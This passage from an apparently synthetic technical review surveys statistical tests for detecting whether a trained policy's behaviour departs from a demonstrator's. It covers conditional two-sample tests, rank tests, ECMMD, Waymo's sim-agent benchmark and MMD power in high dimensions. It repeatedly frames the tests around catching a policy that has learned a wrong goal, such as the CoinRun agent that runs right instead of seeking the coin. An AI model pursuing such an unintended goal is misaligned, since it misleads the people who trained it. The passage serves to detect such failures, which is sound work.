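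The tester replaces each response with one drawn from the pooled records at nearby inputs, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times to find out how large the statistic gets by chance. This is a smoothed version of shuffling within the crate frames, and it assumes that similar inputs lead to similar responses. Suppose the policy and the demonstrator both jump when a crate is less than two tiles away, but in the records the policy is usually 1.9 tiles away and the demonstrator 2.1. If the tester treats these distances as equivalent, the policy will seem to jump more readily than the demonstrator.

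Yan and Zhang tested the method on simulated data with one input dimension, centering the two sources' inputs one standard deviation apart. When both sources responded alike, with responses rising by 1 per unit of input, the test wrongly found a difference in 5.5 percent of runs with 50 records per source and 4.6 percent with 100. When one source's responses rose by 2 per unit instead, the test detected the difference in 73 percent of runs with 50 records and 96 percent with 100. When the sources had the same average response but one had twice the noise variance, the test detected the difference in only 14 percent of runs with 50 records and 28 percent with 100, although a version with a Gaussian kernel reached 23 and 49 percent.

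They also compared an engine's exhaust at low and high compression, given the richness of the fuel mixture, using 39 and 49 measurements. They found a difference for lean mixtures (p = 0.018) but not for richer ones (p = 0.54). Splitting the inputs into regions this way could show a developer the situations in which a policy departs from the demonstrator.

Close neighbors are harder to find when inputs have more dimensions. Yan and Zhang show that with four or more input dimensions, the error introduced by smoothing no longer shrinks as fast as the sampling noise. This may matter less in practice. In the ten-dimensional simulation by Lee and colleagues, a later version of the test, run without the box, kept its false-alarm rate near 6 percent and had power of 52 percent at the largest sample size.

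The conditional energy distance also gives little weight to unusual situations, where a wrong goal is most likely to show. Yan and Zhang multiply the result for each x by the square of d(x)r(x) when combining results across inputs, which simplifies the computation. If the policy visits two kinds of situation equally often but the demonstrator visits one of them one-ninth as often as the other, the rarer one counts 1/81 as much.

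### Learning to generate responses

Two tests from 2026 use generative models, which are trained to produce new samples that resemble their training data. In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train one generator on the demonstrator's records and another on the policy's. The policy's generator produces a response to each input in the demonstrator's records, and the test compares it with the demonstrator's real response. The demonstrator's generator does the same for the policy's inputs. Each comparison is between two responses to the same input, so the test needs no density ratios or neighbors.

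The generators will make errors, which could look like a difference between the sources. Gao and colleagues limit this problem by multiplying the discrepancies from the two directions, so that under the null hypothesis each generator's error matters only in combination with the other's. Both errors then need only shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. This is a much weaker requirement than n^(−1/2), the usual rate for estimating a simple average. With 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01.

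*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (Zhu and Zhao, 2026) builds on flow matching, a way of training generative models. Flow matching takes a random noise value z₀ and a real response y, and picks a point (1 − t)z₀ + ty on the straight line between them, where the time t runs from 0 to 1. A neural network learns to predict the direction of travel, y − z₀, from the point, t and the input x. Following the predicted directions turns noise into realistic responses. Under certain regularity conditions, two sources have the same distribution of responses to each input if and only if their average directions are the same at every point, time and input.

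Without generating any responses, the test trains one network to predict the direction from the pooled records and another to predict which source a record came from. It then multiplies the two networks' errors, much as the generalized covariance measure does. But because the directions describe the whole distribution of responses, this test can also detect differences that leave the average response unchanged.

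For the false-alarm rate to be right in large samples, both networks' errors must shrink to zero as the sample size n grows, and their product must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). Both conditions hold if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). If the source predictor's error shrinks as fast as n^(−1/2), the direction network's error can shrink to zero at any rate. These conditions describe how the errors change as n grows, so a tester with a single dataset cannot check them directly.

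Zhu and Zhao compared their test with those of Gao and colleagues and of Hu and Lei on simulated data, with 2,000 records per source and 500 repetitions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each test rejected at the 0.05 level, for 100 input dimensions and a single numerical response. The alternatives shift the average response in the first model and multiply the noise without changing the average in the second.

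| Test | Model 1, no difference | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 | Model 2, no difference | Noise doubled | Noise tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Zhao | 5.6 | 62.4 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 58.4 | 97.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, diffusion model | 2.4 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 6.8 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| Gao and colleagues, mixture model | 3.8 | 5.4 | 38.2 | 3.4 | 26.8 | 99.8 |
| Hu and Lei, linear classifier | 2.6 | 32.2 | 94.0 | 47.4 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

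The flow-matching test does best on shifts of the average, but it is not always the strongest test. When each response consisted of three numbers instead of one, the diffusion version of Gao and colleagues' test detected the doubled noise in every run, while the flow-matching test detected it in 57 percent of runs.

Hu and Lei's test raised a false alarm in nearly half the runs of the second model, probably because the two sources' inputs hardly overlapped. The centers of the two input distributions were four standard deviations apart in that model, compared with two in the first. The best possible classifier could identify the source from the input alone 98 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent in the first model. When inputs overlap this little, density ratios become extreme, and small errors in estimating them have large effects. With only five input dimensions, the inputs overlapped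 much more, and the false-alarm rate was 5.4 percent. But the test still detected a two- to fivefold increase in noise only 6 to 10 percent of the time, probably because a linear classifier cannot represent a change in spread.

All these simulations generated responses from simple formulas, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They show how the tests behave when the true answer is known, but none involved a trained policy or a human demonstrator. The tests also do not account for the dependence between frames of the same game.

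### Where the inputs do not overlap

The tests for separately recorded inputs all rely on the overlap assumption, which requires that any set of inputs with positive probability for one source also has positive probability for the other. Hu and Lei explain that without overlap, comparing responses is meaningless for some inputs. If the demonstrator never encounters an input x, any definition of p(y|x) is consistent with the demonstrator's behavior.

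The racing policy that drifts onto the grass, where the demonstrator never drives, violates this assumption. Since d(x) = 0 for grass frames, reweighting gives those policy records a weight of zero, so the test excludes whatever the policy did there. They also drop out of the conditional energy distance, which multiplies by d(x). In Zhu and Zhao's test, the signal at each input contains the factor π(1 − π), where π is the probability that a record with that input came from a given source. This factor is zero on the grass because every record there comes from the policy.

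Gao and colleagues' method would still produce a result there, but a questionable one. A generator trained on the demonstrator's records, which contain only road, would have to extrapolate a response to each grass frame. A discrepancy could then mean that the policy drives differently from the demonstrator, or just that the generator extrapolated poorly.

Even when the demonstrator's and the policy's inputs overlap, the demonstrator may have too few examples of some inputs for a useful comparison. Suppose the demonstrator drives on the grass in one frame out of 1,000 and the policy in half of its frames. To compare the two on the policy's inputs, the tester has to weight each of the demonstrator's grass frames by 0.5/0.001 = 500. Among 10,000 demonstrator frames, about ten show grass, so half of the total weight falls on about ten responses.

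In CoinRun, how much the records overlap depends on which levels the player was recorded in. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in the player's levels but in the middle in the agent's, only the agent's records show a coin in the middle, so no test on these records can determine whether the player would have taken it. If the player's levels also have coins in the middle, the records overlap where the player and the agent approach the coin, and a test can detect that the player goes for it while the agent runs on.

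Collecting more records of the same kind does not fill such gaps. The tester can instead ask the demonstrator to respond to the policy's inputs, as in DAgger, or run the policy on inputs that already have recorded responses from the demonstrator.

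## What changes when the policy is run on the demonstrator's inputs?

A tester can run a trained policy on any input as many times as they like, including inputs from held-out demonstrations, which were not used to train the policy. The policy and the demonstrator have then responded to the same inputs, so the tester no longer has to correct for a difference in inputs.

If the tester draws m responses from the policy at an input x, there are m + 1 responses to x, including the demonstrator's recorded one. Under the null hypothesis, p(y|x) = q(y|x), so all m + 1 are independent draws from one distribution. They are therefore exchangeable, and the demonstrator's response is equally likely to take any place among them. This holds at each input separately, even if the input is unique or responses change abruptly from one input to the next. A test that relies only on this fact keeps its false-alarm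 rate at any sample size.

The theorem by Lee and colleagues rules out a valid and powerful test for continuous inputs recorded separately, so it does not apply here. In the driving example, a demonstrator and a policy that both follow the ninth decimal always respond alike at the same distance, while a policy that accelerates wherever the demonstrator brakes responds differently every time. The tester can tell these cases apart without knowing that the ninth decimal matters.

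### Ranking the demonstration

To use exchangeability, the tester needs a score, which is a rule that turns each response into a number. In the rank test, the tester scores the demonstration and the policy's m responses at each input, then records the demonstration's rank among all m + 1, breaking ties at random. If the demonstrator and the policy have the same distribution of responses at each input, every rank has probability 1/(m + 1).

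Suppose a tester has recordings of a human driver at 20 pedestrian crossings, each from a separate trip, and draws nine responses from a driving policy at each one. The score is the car's speed over the crossing. If the policy and the driver behave alike, which is the null hypothesis, the human's speed should be the lowest of the ten at about two crossings, but it is the lowest at six. Under the null hypothesis, the number of crossings where the human is slowest follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and a probability of 0.1, so the probability of six or more is about 0.011. The tester rejects the null hypothesis. Because the human is slowest more often than expected, the result suggests that the policy takes crossings too fast.

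That p-value is correct only if the tester decided beforehand to count how many demonstrations ranked lowest. A tester who instead picked whichever of the ten ranks held the most demonstrations would find at least six in it about 11 percent of the time, even when nothing is wrong.

A tester who isn't looking for a particular rank can check whether the ranks as a whole are uniform. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed this test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to check which language model a provider is serving. They convert each rank to a percentile between 0 and 1. The percentile (L + U(T + 1))/(m + 1) is exactly uniform under the null hypothesis, where L is the number of the policy's m draws that score lower than the demonstration, T is the number that tie with it, and U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues use (L + UT)/m, which is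 nearly the same when m is large.

They then apply the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the n percentiles as r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ and compares each with the place it would have if all were evenly spaced:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

A large ω² is evidence against uniformity. In the crossing example, if six percentiles are spread evenly below 0.1 and the other fourteen evenly above it, ω² is about 0.27 and the p-value is roughly 0.17. The same data gave a p-value of 0.011 for a rank chosen in advance. The p-value is higher here because this test allows for every kind of departure from uniformity. A tester who suspects a particular proxy goal should therefore choose a test for that goal before looking at the data.

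The choice of score matters even more, because a test that scores only speed over the crossing cannot detect a policy that swerves. Zhu and colleagues point out that a score is guaranteed to preserve every difference only if it gives each possible response its own number, which is generally impractical. For text, they compared five scores by how well each separated the responses of two models, and the log-rank did best. At each step, a language model ranks all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) by probability, and the log-rank is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens the response used. If the policy generates text, its own probabilities could supply this ranking. The score may depend on the policy, as long as the tester applies the same rule to all m + 1 responses.

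The test is also sensitive to differences in randomness. If a policy always gives its most likely response, all nine draws are identical, and a driver's speeds, which vary from trip to trip, fall above or below all of them. The ranks then cluster at the two ends and the test rejects, even if the policy's speed is exactly the driver's average.

The rank test also misses differences that cancel across inputs. Suppose the driver brakes at every crossing in the wet and at none in the dry, while the policy brakes half the time in any weather. If half the recorded crossings are wet, and the score is 1 for braking and 0 otherwise, the demonstrations rank high in the wet and low in the dry, and their pooled ranks are exactly uniform. The test therefore rejects no more often than it would for a perfect copy of the driver.

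### The expected conditional MMD

Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, measure the difference at each input before averaging, so that opposite differences cannot cancel. Their measure, the expected conditional MMD (ECMMD), is defined by

ECMMD² = average over x of MMD²(p(·|x), q(·|x)).

With a characteristic kernel, the average squared MMD is zero only if the policy and the demonstrator have the same response distribution at every input, except on a set of inputs with zero probability. In the braking example, with a kernel that multiplies the two scores, the squared MMD is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 in the wet and (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 in the dry, so the average is 0.25.

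Estimating the MMD at a single input would take several demonstrator responses to that input, and usually there is only one. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore combine each input with similar ones. Let yᵢ be the demonstrator's response to input i and ŷᵢ one response from the policy to the same input. For two inputs i and j, they compute

h(i, j) = k(yᵢ, yⱼ) + k(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) − k(yᵢ, ŷⱼ) − k(ŷᵢ, yⱼ)

and average this over every input i and its K nearest neighbors j. With the multiplying kernel, h(i, j) is simply (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)(yⱼ − ŷⱼ), the product of the gaps between demonstrator and policy at the two inputs. If the policy errs in the same direction in similar situations, the products tend to be positive. In the wet, both gaps average +0.5, and in the dry both average −0.5, so the product averages 0.25 either way.

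This use of neighbors is safer than the smoothing in Yan and Zhang's test, which can make a difference in inputs look like a difference in responses. Here, each gap is the difference between the policy's and the demonstrator's responses to the same input. Under the null hypothesis, each gap averages zero at its own input, so the product of two gaps averages zero even if their inputs have nothing in common. But poor neighbors can reduce the test's power. If the measure of distance between inputs ignored the weather, about half the neighbors of a wet crossing would be dry, and the positive and negative products would cancel again.

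The tester multiplies the estimate by √(nK), where n is the number of inputs, and divides by an estimate of the standard deviation. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that in large samples this ratio follows a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects when the ratio is beyond ±1.96. The ordinary MMD has no simple threshold like this. The proof requires K to grow more slowly than n^(1/44), which is only about 1.4 when n is a million, so K effectively has to stay fixed. Their experiments use far more neighbors than this, but the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent. In simulations with 100 inputs and 15 or 25 neighbors, it was between 3.2 and 6.6 percent.

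A second version avoids large-sample theory by drawing more responses from the policy. The tester draws M + 1 policy responses at each input and reserves one to pair with the demonstration. The tester computes the statistic on these pairs, then recomputes it M times, each time replacing the demonstration at every input with a different one of the remaining M responses. If the policy and the demonstrator respond alike, the M + 1 statistics are exchangeable. If B of the M recomputed statistics are at least as large in absolute value as the original, the p-value is (B + 1)/(M + 1), the same formula as for random shuffles. This version controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size.

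Chatterjee and colleagues applied both versions of the test to image classifiers to check whether their predicted probabilities were accurate. A network that gives many photos an 80 percent chance of showing a bird is calibrated if about 80 percent of those photos do show birds. Here the input is the predicted probability, and the two responses being compared are the photo's true label and a label drawn at random with that probability. They trained one network to distinguish birds from cats and another to distinguish cats from dogs, then ran the tests 100 times, each time on 1,000 photos chosen at random from those held out of training. The tests rejected calibration every time for both networks. After the researchers corrected the probabilities using separate photos, the tests rejected calibration in 5 to 8 percent of runs for birds and cats and in 13 to 17 percent for cats and dogs. The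 higher rate for cats and dogs suggests that some miscalibration remained, but the percentages are rough because the runs reused many of the same photos.

As when comparing a policy with a demonstrator, each input in this task has one real answer, and the tester can draw as many answers from the model as they want. This task is much easier because each input and each response is a single number.

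The tester should also fix K in advance, as another of their applications shows. They compared the daily output of two offshore wind turbines over 475 days, given conditions such as wind speed and humidity. The p-value for a difference was 0.115 with 20 neighbors and 0.110 with 35, but 0.037 with 40. They read this as a mild difference that takes many neighbors to detect. That may be right, but a tester who tried six values of K and reported only the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence.

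### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo, which develops driverless cars, has compared policies with recorded behavior in this way on a large scale since 2023. It needs realistic simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians to test its cars against. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) introduced a public benchmark that defines realism as matching the distribution of real behavior. Formal contests ran through 2025. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active.

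Under the current rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic, then simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, each covering every road user visible at the start. Waymo has only one recorded continuation for each scene, which it keeps secret for the test scenes. The input x is therefore the map and the opening second, the demonstration is the recorded continuation, and the 32 simulations are the policy's draws.

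The score measures how probable the real continuation is, judging by the simulated ones. Because 32 samples are too few to compare whole traffic scenes, the benchmark reduces them to ten features, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. The 2025 version added running a red light. For each feature, a histogram of the simulated values gives a probability for the range that contains the real value. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as a weighted sum over features of the geometric mean of these probabilities across road users and time steps. For example, if a car's real speeds at two moments fall in ranges that hold 50 and 8 percent of the simulated speeds, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2.

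*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compiles results on the 2025 leaderboard metric. Road users that keep their initial speed and direction score 0.3985, the best learned method listed scores 0.7855, and 32 exact copies of the real continuation score 0.8330. The exact copies score below 1 because the metric does not require the same behavior at the same instant. A car that speeds up over eight seconds passes through many speeds, so no single speed range gets a probability of 1.

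The score also rewards variety. Montali and colleagues found that a model scored 11 percent higher when it produced 32 different continuations than when it repeated its most likely one 32 times.

A benchmark score has no null hypothesis or false-alarm rate, but a tester could turn this one into a rank test. Each scene has 32 simulated continuations and one real one. The tester could score each continuation against histograms built from the other 32 and record the real one's rank. If the simulator were perfect, every rank would be equally likely. With about 45,000 test scenes, the test would detect very small differences, so it would probably reject every current entry. Some scenes are also not independent, because Waymo cut them from longer recordings with varying overlap.

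The choice of features strongly affects the score. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse notes that collisions and leaving the road carry half the total weight. The score counts only whether such an event happens in a simulation, so one brief contact lowers it as much as ten crashes. On a cleaned dataset, 32 simulations copied from the real continuation scored 0.82. When Cornelisse added one collision to each, the score fell to 0.57. Adding a collision at every time step of a single simulation barely changed the score.

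The demonstrations also contain errors. In 5,000 random scenes of ordinary driving, Cornelisse found that 4.2 percent of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3 percent left the road. Cornelisse attributed the collisions almost entirely to mislabeled data. A hypothetical policy that reproduced the human paths exactly, but without the collisions or road departures, scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

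A policy can also resemble human drivers more closely while driving worse. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model that imitated 52 days of human driving with policies that learned by driving among copies of themselves. The imitator had the highest realism score, 0.755, although it collided more and completed fewer tasks. The highest realism score among the other policies was 0.725, from one that also used some human data. A score for detecting divergence from a demonstrator should behave this way, because it is meant to measure whether the policy acts like the demonstrator.

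A bigger concern for detecting a wrong goal is that none of the ten features records where a road user is heading. A simulated car that took the wrong exit at the usual speed and with the usual turns might lose very few points.

### What the demonstrator's situations can hide

The tester must hold out the demonstrations from training because exchangeability fails if the policy has learned from the recorded response. Suppose a policy has memorized every demonstration and replays the recorded response whenever it sees the same input. At the 20 crossings, all nine draws would tie with the human's speed, and breaking ties at random would produce uniform ranks. The policy would pass even if it could not handle new crossings. The tester should hold out whole trips rather than individual frames.

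Training on the score itself is a subtler problem, because it improves the features that the score covers and gives no direct incentive to fix the rest. Ahmadi and colleagues used Waymo's realism score as the reward for further training, and raised their model's score from 0.7824 to 0.7867 on the hidden test scenes. The model had not seen those scenes, so the gain did not come from memorizing them. But they caution that scores may be leveling off partly because the metric is inadequate. A developer who wants independent evidence should hold out a different score as well as different demonstrations.

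Running the policy on the demonstrator's inputs also means it isn't tested in the situations its own actions would lead to. If each input is a single frame, the racing policy that steers slightly too little is always compared on the road, where the demonstrator was. The test can then detect the small steering difference without distortion from compounding error, but it doesn't show what the policy would do after drifting onto the grass.

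A longer response partly solves this. In Waymo's challenge, the simulated road users start from a recorded situation and then react to the scene as it develops, so a small early error can grow for eight seconds. Lu and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their model and the leaders to collisions and road departures that are consistent with errors building up this way. But a difference in the final seconds may again reflect one small mistake at the start.

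Longer responses don't help if both goals lead to the same behavior from every starting situation. On held-out CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, for example, the inputs would match perfectly and the false-alarm rate would be exact, but the agent and a coin-seeking player would both run right.

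## How much data does the test need in high dimensions?

Recording longer responses gives a tester more chances to see a wrong goal, but it also makes each record larger. A trajectory is the full sequence of inputs and responses from one run. If a tester stores five numbers, such as position and speed, at each of 200 steps, one trajectory is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The policy and the demonstrator may differ in only a few of those numbers, and random variation in the others can make the difference hard to detect.

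### An accurate estimate and a weak test

An accurate estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't make a powerful test if the true MMD is tiny. The Gaussian kernel gives a similarity between 0 and 1, so the error in an average similarity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n records, whatever the dimension. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that this fact has misled people into thinking the test works well in high dimensions.

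To compare dimensions fairly, they hold the KL divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension d grows, because it determines how hard the distributions are to tell apart. In their simplest example, both distributions are normal, with independent coordinates of variance 1. One is centered at the origin and the other at (1, 0, …, 0), so the KL divergence is 1/2 for every d. Moving the second center to (1, 1, …, 1) would raise the divergence to d/2 and make the task easier as d grows. Gretton and colleagues had made that choice in one experiment and found that dimension had little effect on power. In a simulation in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021), power even rose between 50 and 100 dimensions, because the distributions moved further apart.

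The result also depends on the kernel's bandwidth γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance: k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/γ²). A common rule, the median heuristic, sets γ to the median distance between records, so γ² is about 2d here. With this bandwidth,

MMD² ≈ 1/(e(d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718.

This is 0.0036 for d = 100 and 0.000037 for d = 10,000. In 10,000 dimensions, a tester who always guessed 0 would estimate it very accurately but have no power.

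The test's power depends on how large the true MMD² is relative to the noise in its estimate. With 100 records from each source, the estimate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0010 for d = 100 and 0.00010 for d = 10,000. This hundredfold increase in dimension reduces the true value by a factor of 100 but the noise by only a factor of 10, so the true value falls from 3.5 standard deviations to 0.35.

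A follow-up by Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, gives a formula for the power. For this example, with n records from each source and a cut-off of 0.05, it becomes

power ≈ Φ((n − 1.645√(8d)) / √(8d + 8n)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With n = 100, power is 91 percent for d = 100 and 10 percent for d = 10,000. Reaching 80 percent takes about 78 records from each source for d = 100, 231 for d = 1,000 and 712 for d = 10,000. In very high dimensions, the required sample grows in proportion to √d.

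A faster version of the test compares each record with only a few others, so its computing time grows in proportion to n instead of n². The number of records it needs grows in proportion to d. The power formula in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* gives about 5,000 records from each source for d = 100 and 495,000 for d = 10,000.

Ramdas and colleagues also prove that if the tester knows the size of the shift but not its direction, no test has higher worst-case power than the full MMD test in the limit of many dimensions. The test needs the extra data because the direction is unknown. The table gives the approximate number of records needed from each source for 80 percent power when d = 1,000. In the last column, the shift has the same total length but affects all coordinates equally.

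| Test | Shift of 1 in one coordinate | Shift spread over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only in the correct direction | 13 | 13 |
| Tests each coordinate at a cut-off of 0.05/1,000 | 48 | 2,500 |
| MMD, all pairs | 231 | 231 |
| MMD, linear time | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Which case applies to a policy depends on how the wrong goal affects the record. If it changes only whether the agent picks up the coin, every additional number adds noise. But if the agent keeps running right at hundreds of steps where the player would turn back, each of those steps adds to the KL divergence, and a longer record may make detection easier.

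These figures assume normal distributions that differ only in their means. Without such an assumption, the test can need far more data. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) considers whether two sources differ near one particular point, assuming little more than smoothness. Under its bound, halving the squared difference to be detected multiplies the data needed by 2^((2+d)/2), where d is the number of dimensions. That factor is 4 in two dimensions and about 2,000 in twenty.

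### What ordinary distances miss

In very high dimensions, tests that use ordinary straight-line distance can miss whole classes of difference. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) studies the energy distance, which compares distances between the two sources with distances within each, as Yan and Zhang's test does at each input. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so with many weakly dependent coordinates, the random parts largely average out, and almost every pair of records from the same two sources is about equally far apart.

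The typical squared distance between a record from one source and a record from the other is the sum of the two sources' total variances and the squared distance between their means. Chakraborty and Zhang prove that, as the dimension grows with the sample size fixed, the leading part of the energy distance depends only on these quantities. That leading part is zero whenever the two sources have the same means and the same total variance.

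Suppose a record lists how far to the side a car passes each of 1,000 obstacles. The demonstrator passes exactly one meter to the left or right, with equal probability. The policy's sideways position follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one meter, so it often hits the obstacle. The means and variances match, and a test on ordinary distances between whole records would have almost no power. But a histogram of positions at a single obstacle would make the difference obvious.

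Chakraborty and Zhang's remedy is to divide the coordinates into small groups, measure a distance within each group, and take the square root of the sum. If each group holds one coordinate, the distance between records x and x′ is √(Σ|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|). In high dimensions, a test with this distance can detect any difference in the distribution of a single group, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to d.

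The test can still miss a difference in how the groups relate to one another. In CoinRun, an agent and a player might find coins on their left equally often and move left equally often, but only the player moves left because the coin is there. To detect this, the tester has to put the coin's position and the direction of movement in the same group. Chakraborty and Zhang acknowledge that choosing groups may require knowledge of the subject.

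Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) observed this failure in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, in data streams where the relation between features and labels changed but the features' distribution did not. In two of five families of simulated streams, testing each column separately detected none of the changes, while kernel tests and tests on random combinations of columns detected all of them.

### Choosing features and kernels

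The simplest remedy is to reduce each trajectory to a few features that a wrong goal would probably change, such as whether the agent took the coin. As the table shows, a good choice of features can cut the required sample from hundreds to about a dozen. But the test then cannot detect differences in anything the features leave out, such as a simulated car's destination in Waymo's benchmark.

The test can need less data than the size of each record suggests. A CoinRun frame has thousands of pixels, but a much smaller set of facts, such as the level's layout and the character's position, determines most of them. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) shows that when a few underlying quantities determine the data, the power of a kernel test depends on how many there are (the intrinsic dimension), not on the number of pixels. The regression tests in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests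 via Regression* have a similar property.

The tester also has to choose a kernel bandwidth. Ramdas and colleagues found that all bandwidths at least as large as the median heuristic's gave the same power to detect differences in the mean, but the choice mattered for differences in covariance. The heuristic fails badly in an example by Reddi and colleagues with Laplace distributions and a matching kernel, where it makes the squared MMD shrink exponentially with the dimension d. A larger bandwidth would make it shrink only as 1/d.

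Fine-grained differences may call for a smaller bandwidth. In *How fine a change can moments see*, Kaleche (2026) deformed collections of embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its input, and searched for the bandwidth that best detected each change. The best bandwidth was close to the spatial size of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements. A tester who doesn't know that size in advance can try several bandwidths, but must then correct for the number tried. Tests on text can replace the Gaussian kernel with a string kernel, which scores shared sequences of characters.

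The tester can learn a kernel instead of choosing one by hand. To do this, they train a network on part of the data to produce features that separate the two sources, then compute the MMD of those features on the rest. This can work even when nobody could write down the relevant features. For example, *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing* (2024) includes a benchmark where the task is to distinguish real photographs from realistic synthetic ones. But as with the classifier test, data used for training can't also be used for testing.

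### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these options on a related task, detecting a change in the images that a classifier receives. They used handwritten digits with 784 pixels and small color photos with 3,072 values. They altered the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing some or all examples of one class, and varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected. They recorded how often each method detected the change at the 0.05 level, given between 10 and 10,000 test images, or at most 1,000 for the MMD because of the computation it requires. The table shows the percentage detected for five of the methods.

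| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one test per pixel | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| Output of an untrained compression network, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Image classifier's probabilities, one test per class | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Classifier trained to separate the two samples | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method overall used the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigned to each class. The classifier trained to separate the two samples did badly with 100 images or fewer, but largely caught up when given more. The size of the change affected detection more than the choice of method did. The best method detected 54 percent of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect 54 percent of small ones.

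With a policy, the equivalent of the winning method would be to use the policy's own outputs or internal features. But a network that learned to run right may hardly represent the coin, so its features could hide the difference that matters. Features from an unrelated network may be safer. In medical imaging, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) found that features from networks trained without labels had much more power to detect changes than features from networks trained with labels. Even a network trained on everyday photographs worked well. Different kinds of change needed different detectors, though, and the most reliable approach combined such features with the monitored model's outputs.

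Features can also come from inside a trained neural network. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) compares datasets using the internal representations of large pre-trained models. *MAGDiff* (2023) uses a classifier's internal activations. It detected noise in handwritten digits with far fewer images than a test on the classifier's output probabilities needed.

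Pullu and colleagues closely reproduced several of Rabanser and colleagues' results, then tried the tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They added an artificial label to each row and changed how the label depended on the other columns in one of four patterns, such as a sudden switch or a change that came and went. When the change flipped 5 to 10 percent of labels, a fast approximation to the MMD flagged 80 percent of the affected windows and 3 percent of the unaffected ones, averaged over the four patterns. When it flipped fewer than 0.6 percent, no test was reliable, even with about 2.75 million rows in each window.

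Testing each column separately flagged every window, whether or not the data had changed. The researchers attribute this to columns that resemble identification numbers, combined with taking the first rows of each window instead of a random sample. A tester comparing trajectories should likewise remove level numbers and timestamps, which can identify the source without revealing anything about behavior.

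### Steps from the same trajectory

Trajectories contain many steps, but these are not independent observations. Suppose a tester has 100 trajectories of 200 steps and averages some quantity, such as speed, over all 20,000 steps. If any two steps from the same trajectory have a correlation of ρ, the average is as precise as one over

mT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent steps, where m is the number of trajectories and T is their length. With ρ = 0.1, this is 20,000/20.9, or about 957.

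Ignoring the correlation causes false alarms. The true standard deviation of the average is √20.9 ≈ 4.6 times what the tester would calculate by assuming independent steps. If the policy and demonstrator behave alike and both have this correlation, a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5 percent would report a difference about 67 percent of the time.

If distant steps in a trajectory are as strongly correlated as neighboring ones, adding trajectories helps much more than lengthening them. This is plausible when some levels are harder than others throughout. A trajectory can then never be worth more than 1/ρ = 10 independent steps, so making each one ten times as long raises the effective number of steps only from 957 to about 996, while doubling the number of trajectories doubles the effective number. If the correlation instead starts at 0.9 for neighboring steps and fades by the same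 factor with each further step, 200 steps are worth about 11 independent ones and 2,000 steps about 106, so longer trajectories do help.

The correlation also depends on which quantity is being compared. Whether the agent is heading for the coin or the wall may stay the same for a whole trajectory. Then ρ is close to 1, and 100 trajectories provide only about 100 observations. This case is likely to apply when the agent has learned a wrong goal.

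A permutation test works in all of these cases without an estimate of ρ, provided the trajectories are independent and the tester shuffles whole trajectories, as with the games earlier. Shuffling single steps would break up correlated sequences and make the shuffled groups look more alike than two real groups would. The tester can still compute the statistic from individual steps, as long as all steps in a trajectory get the same label in each shuffle.

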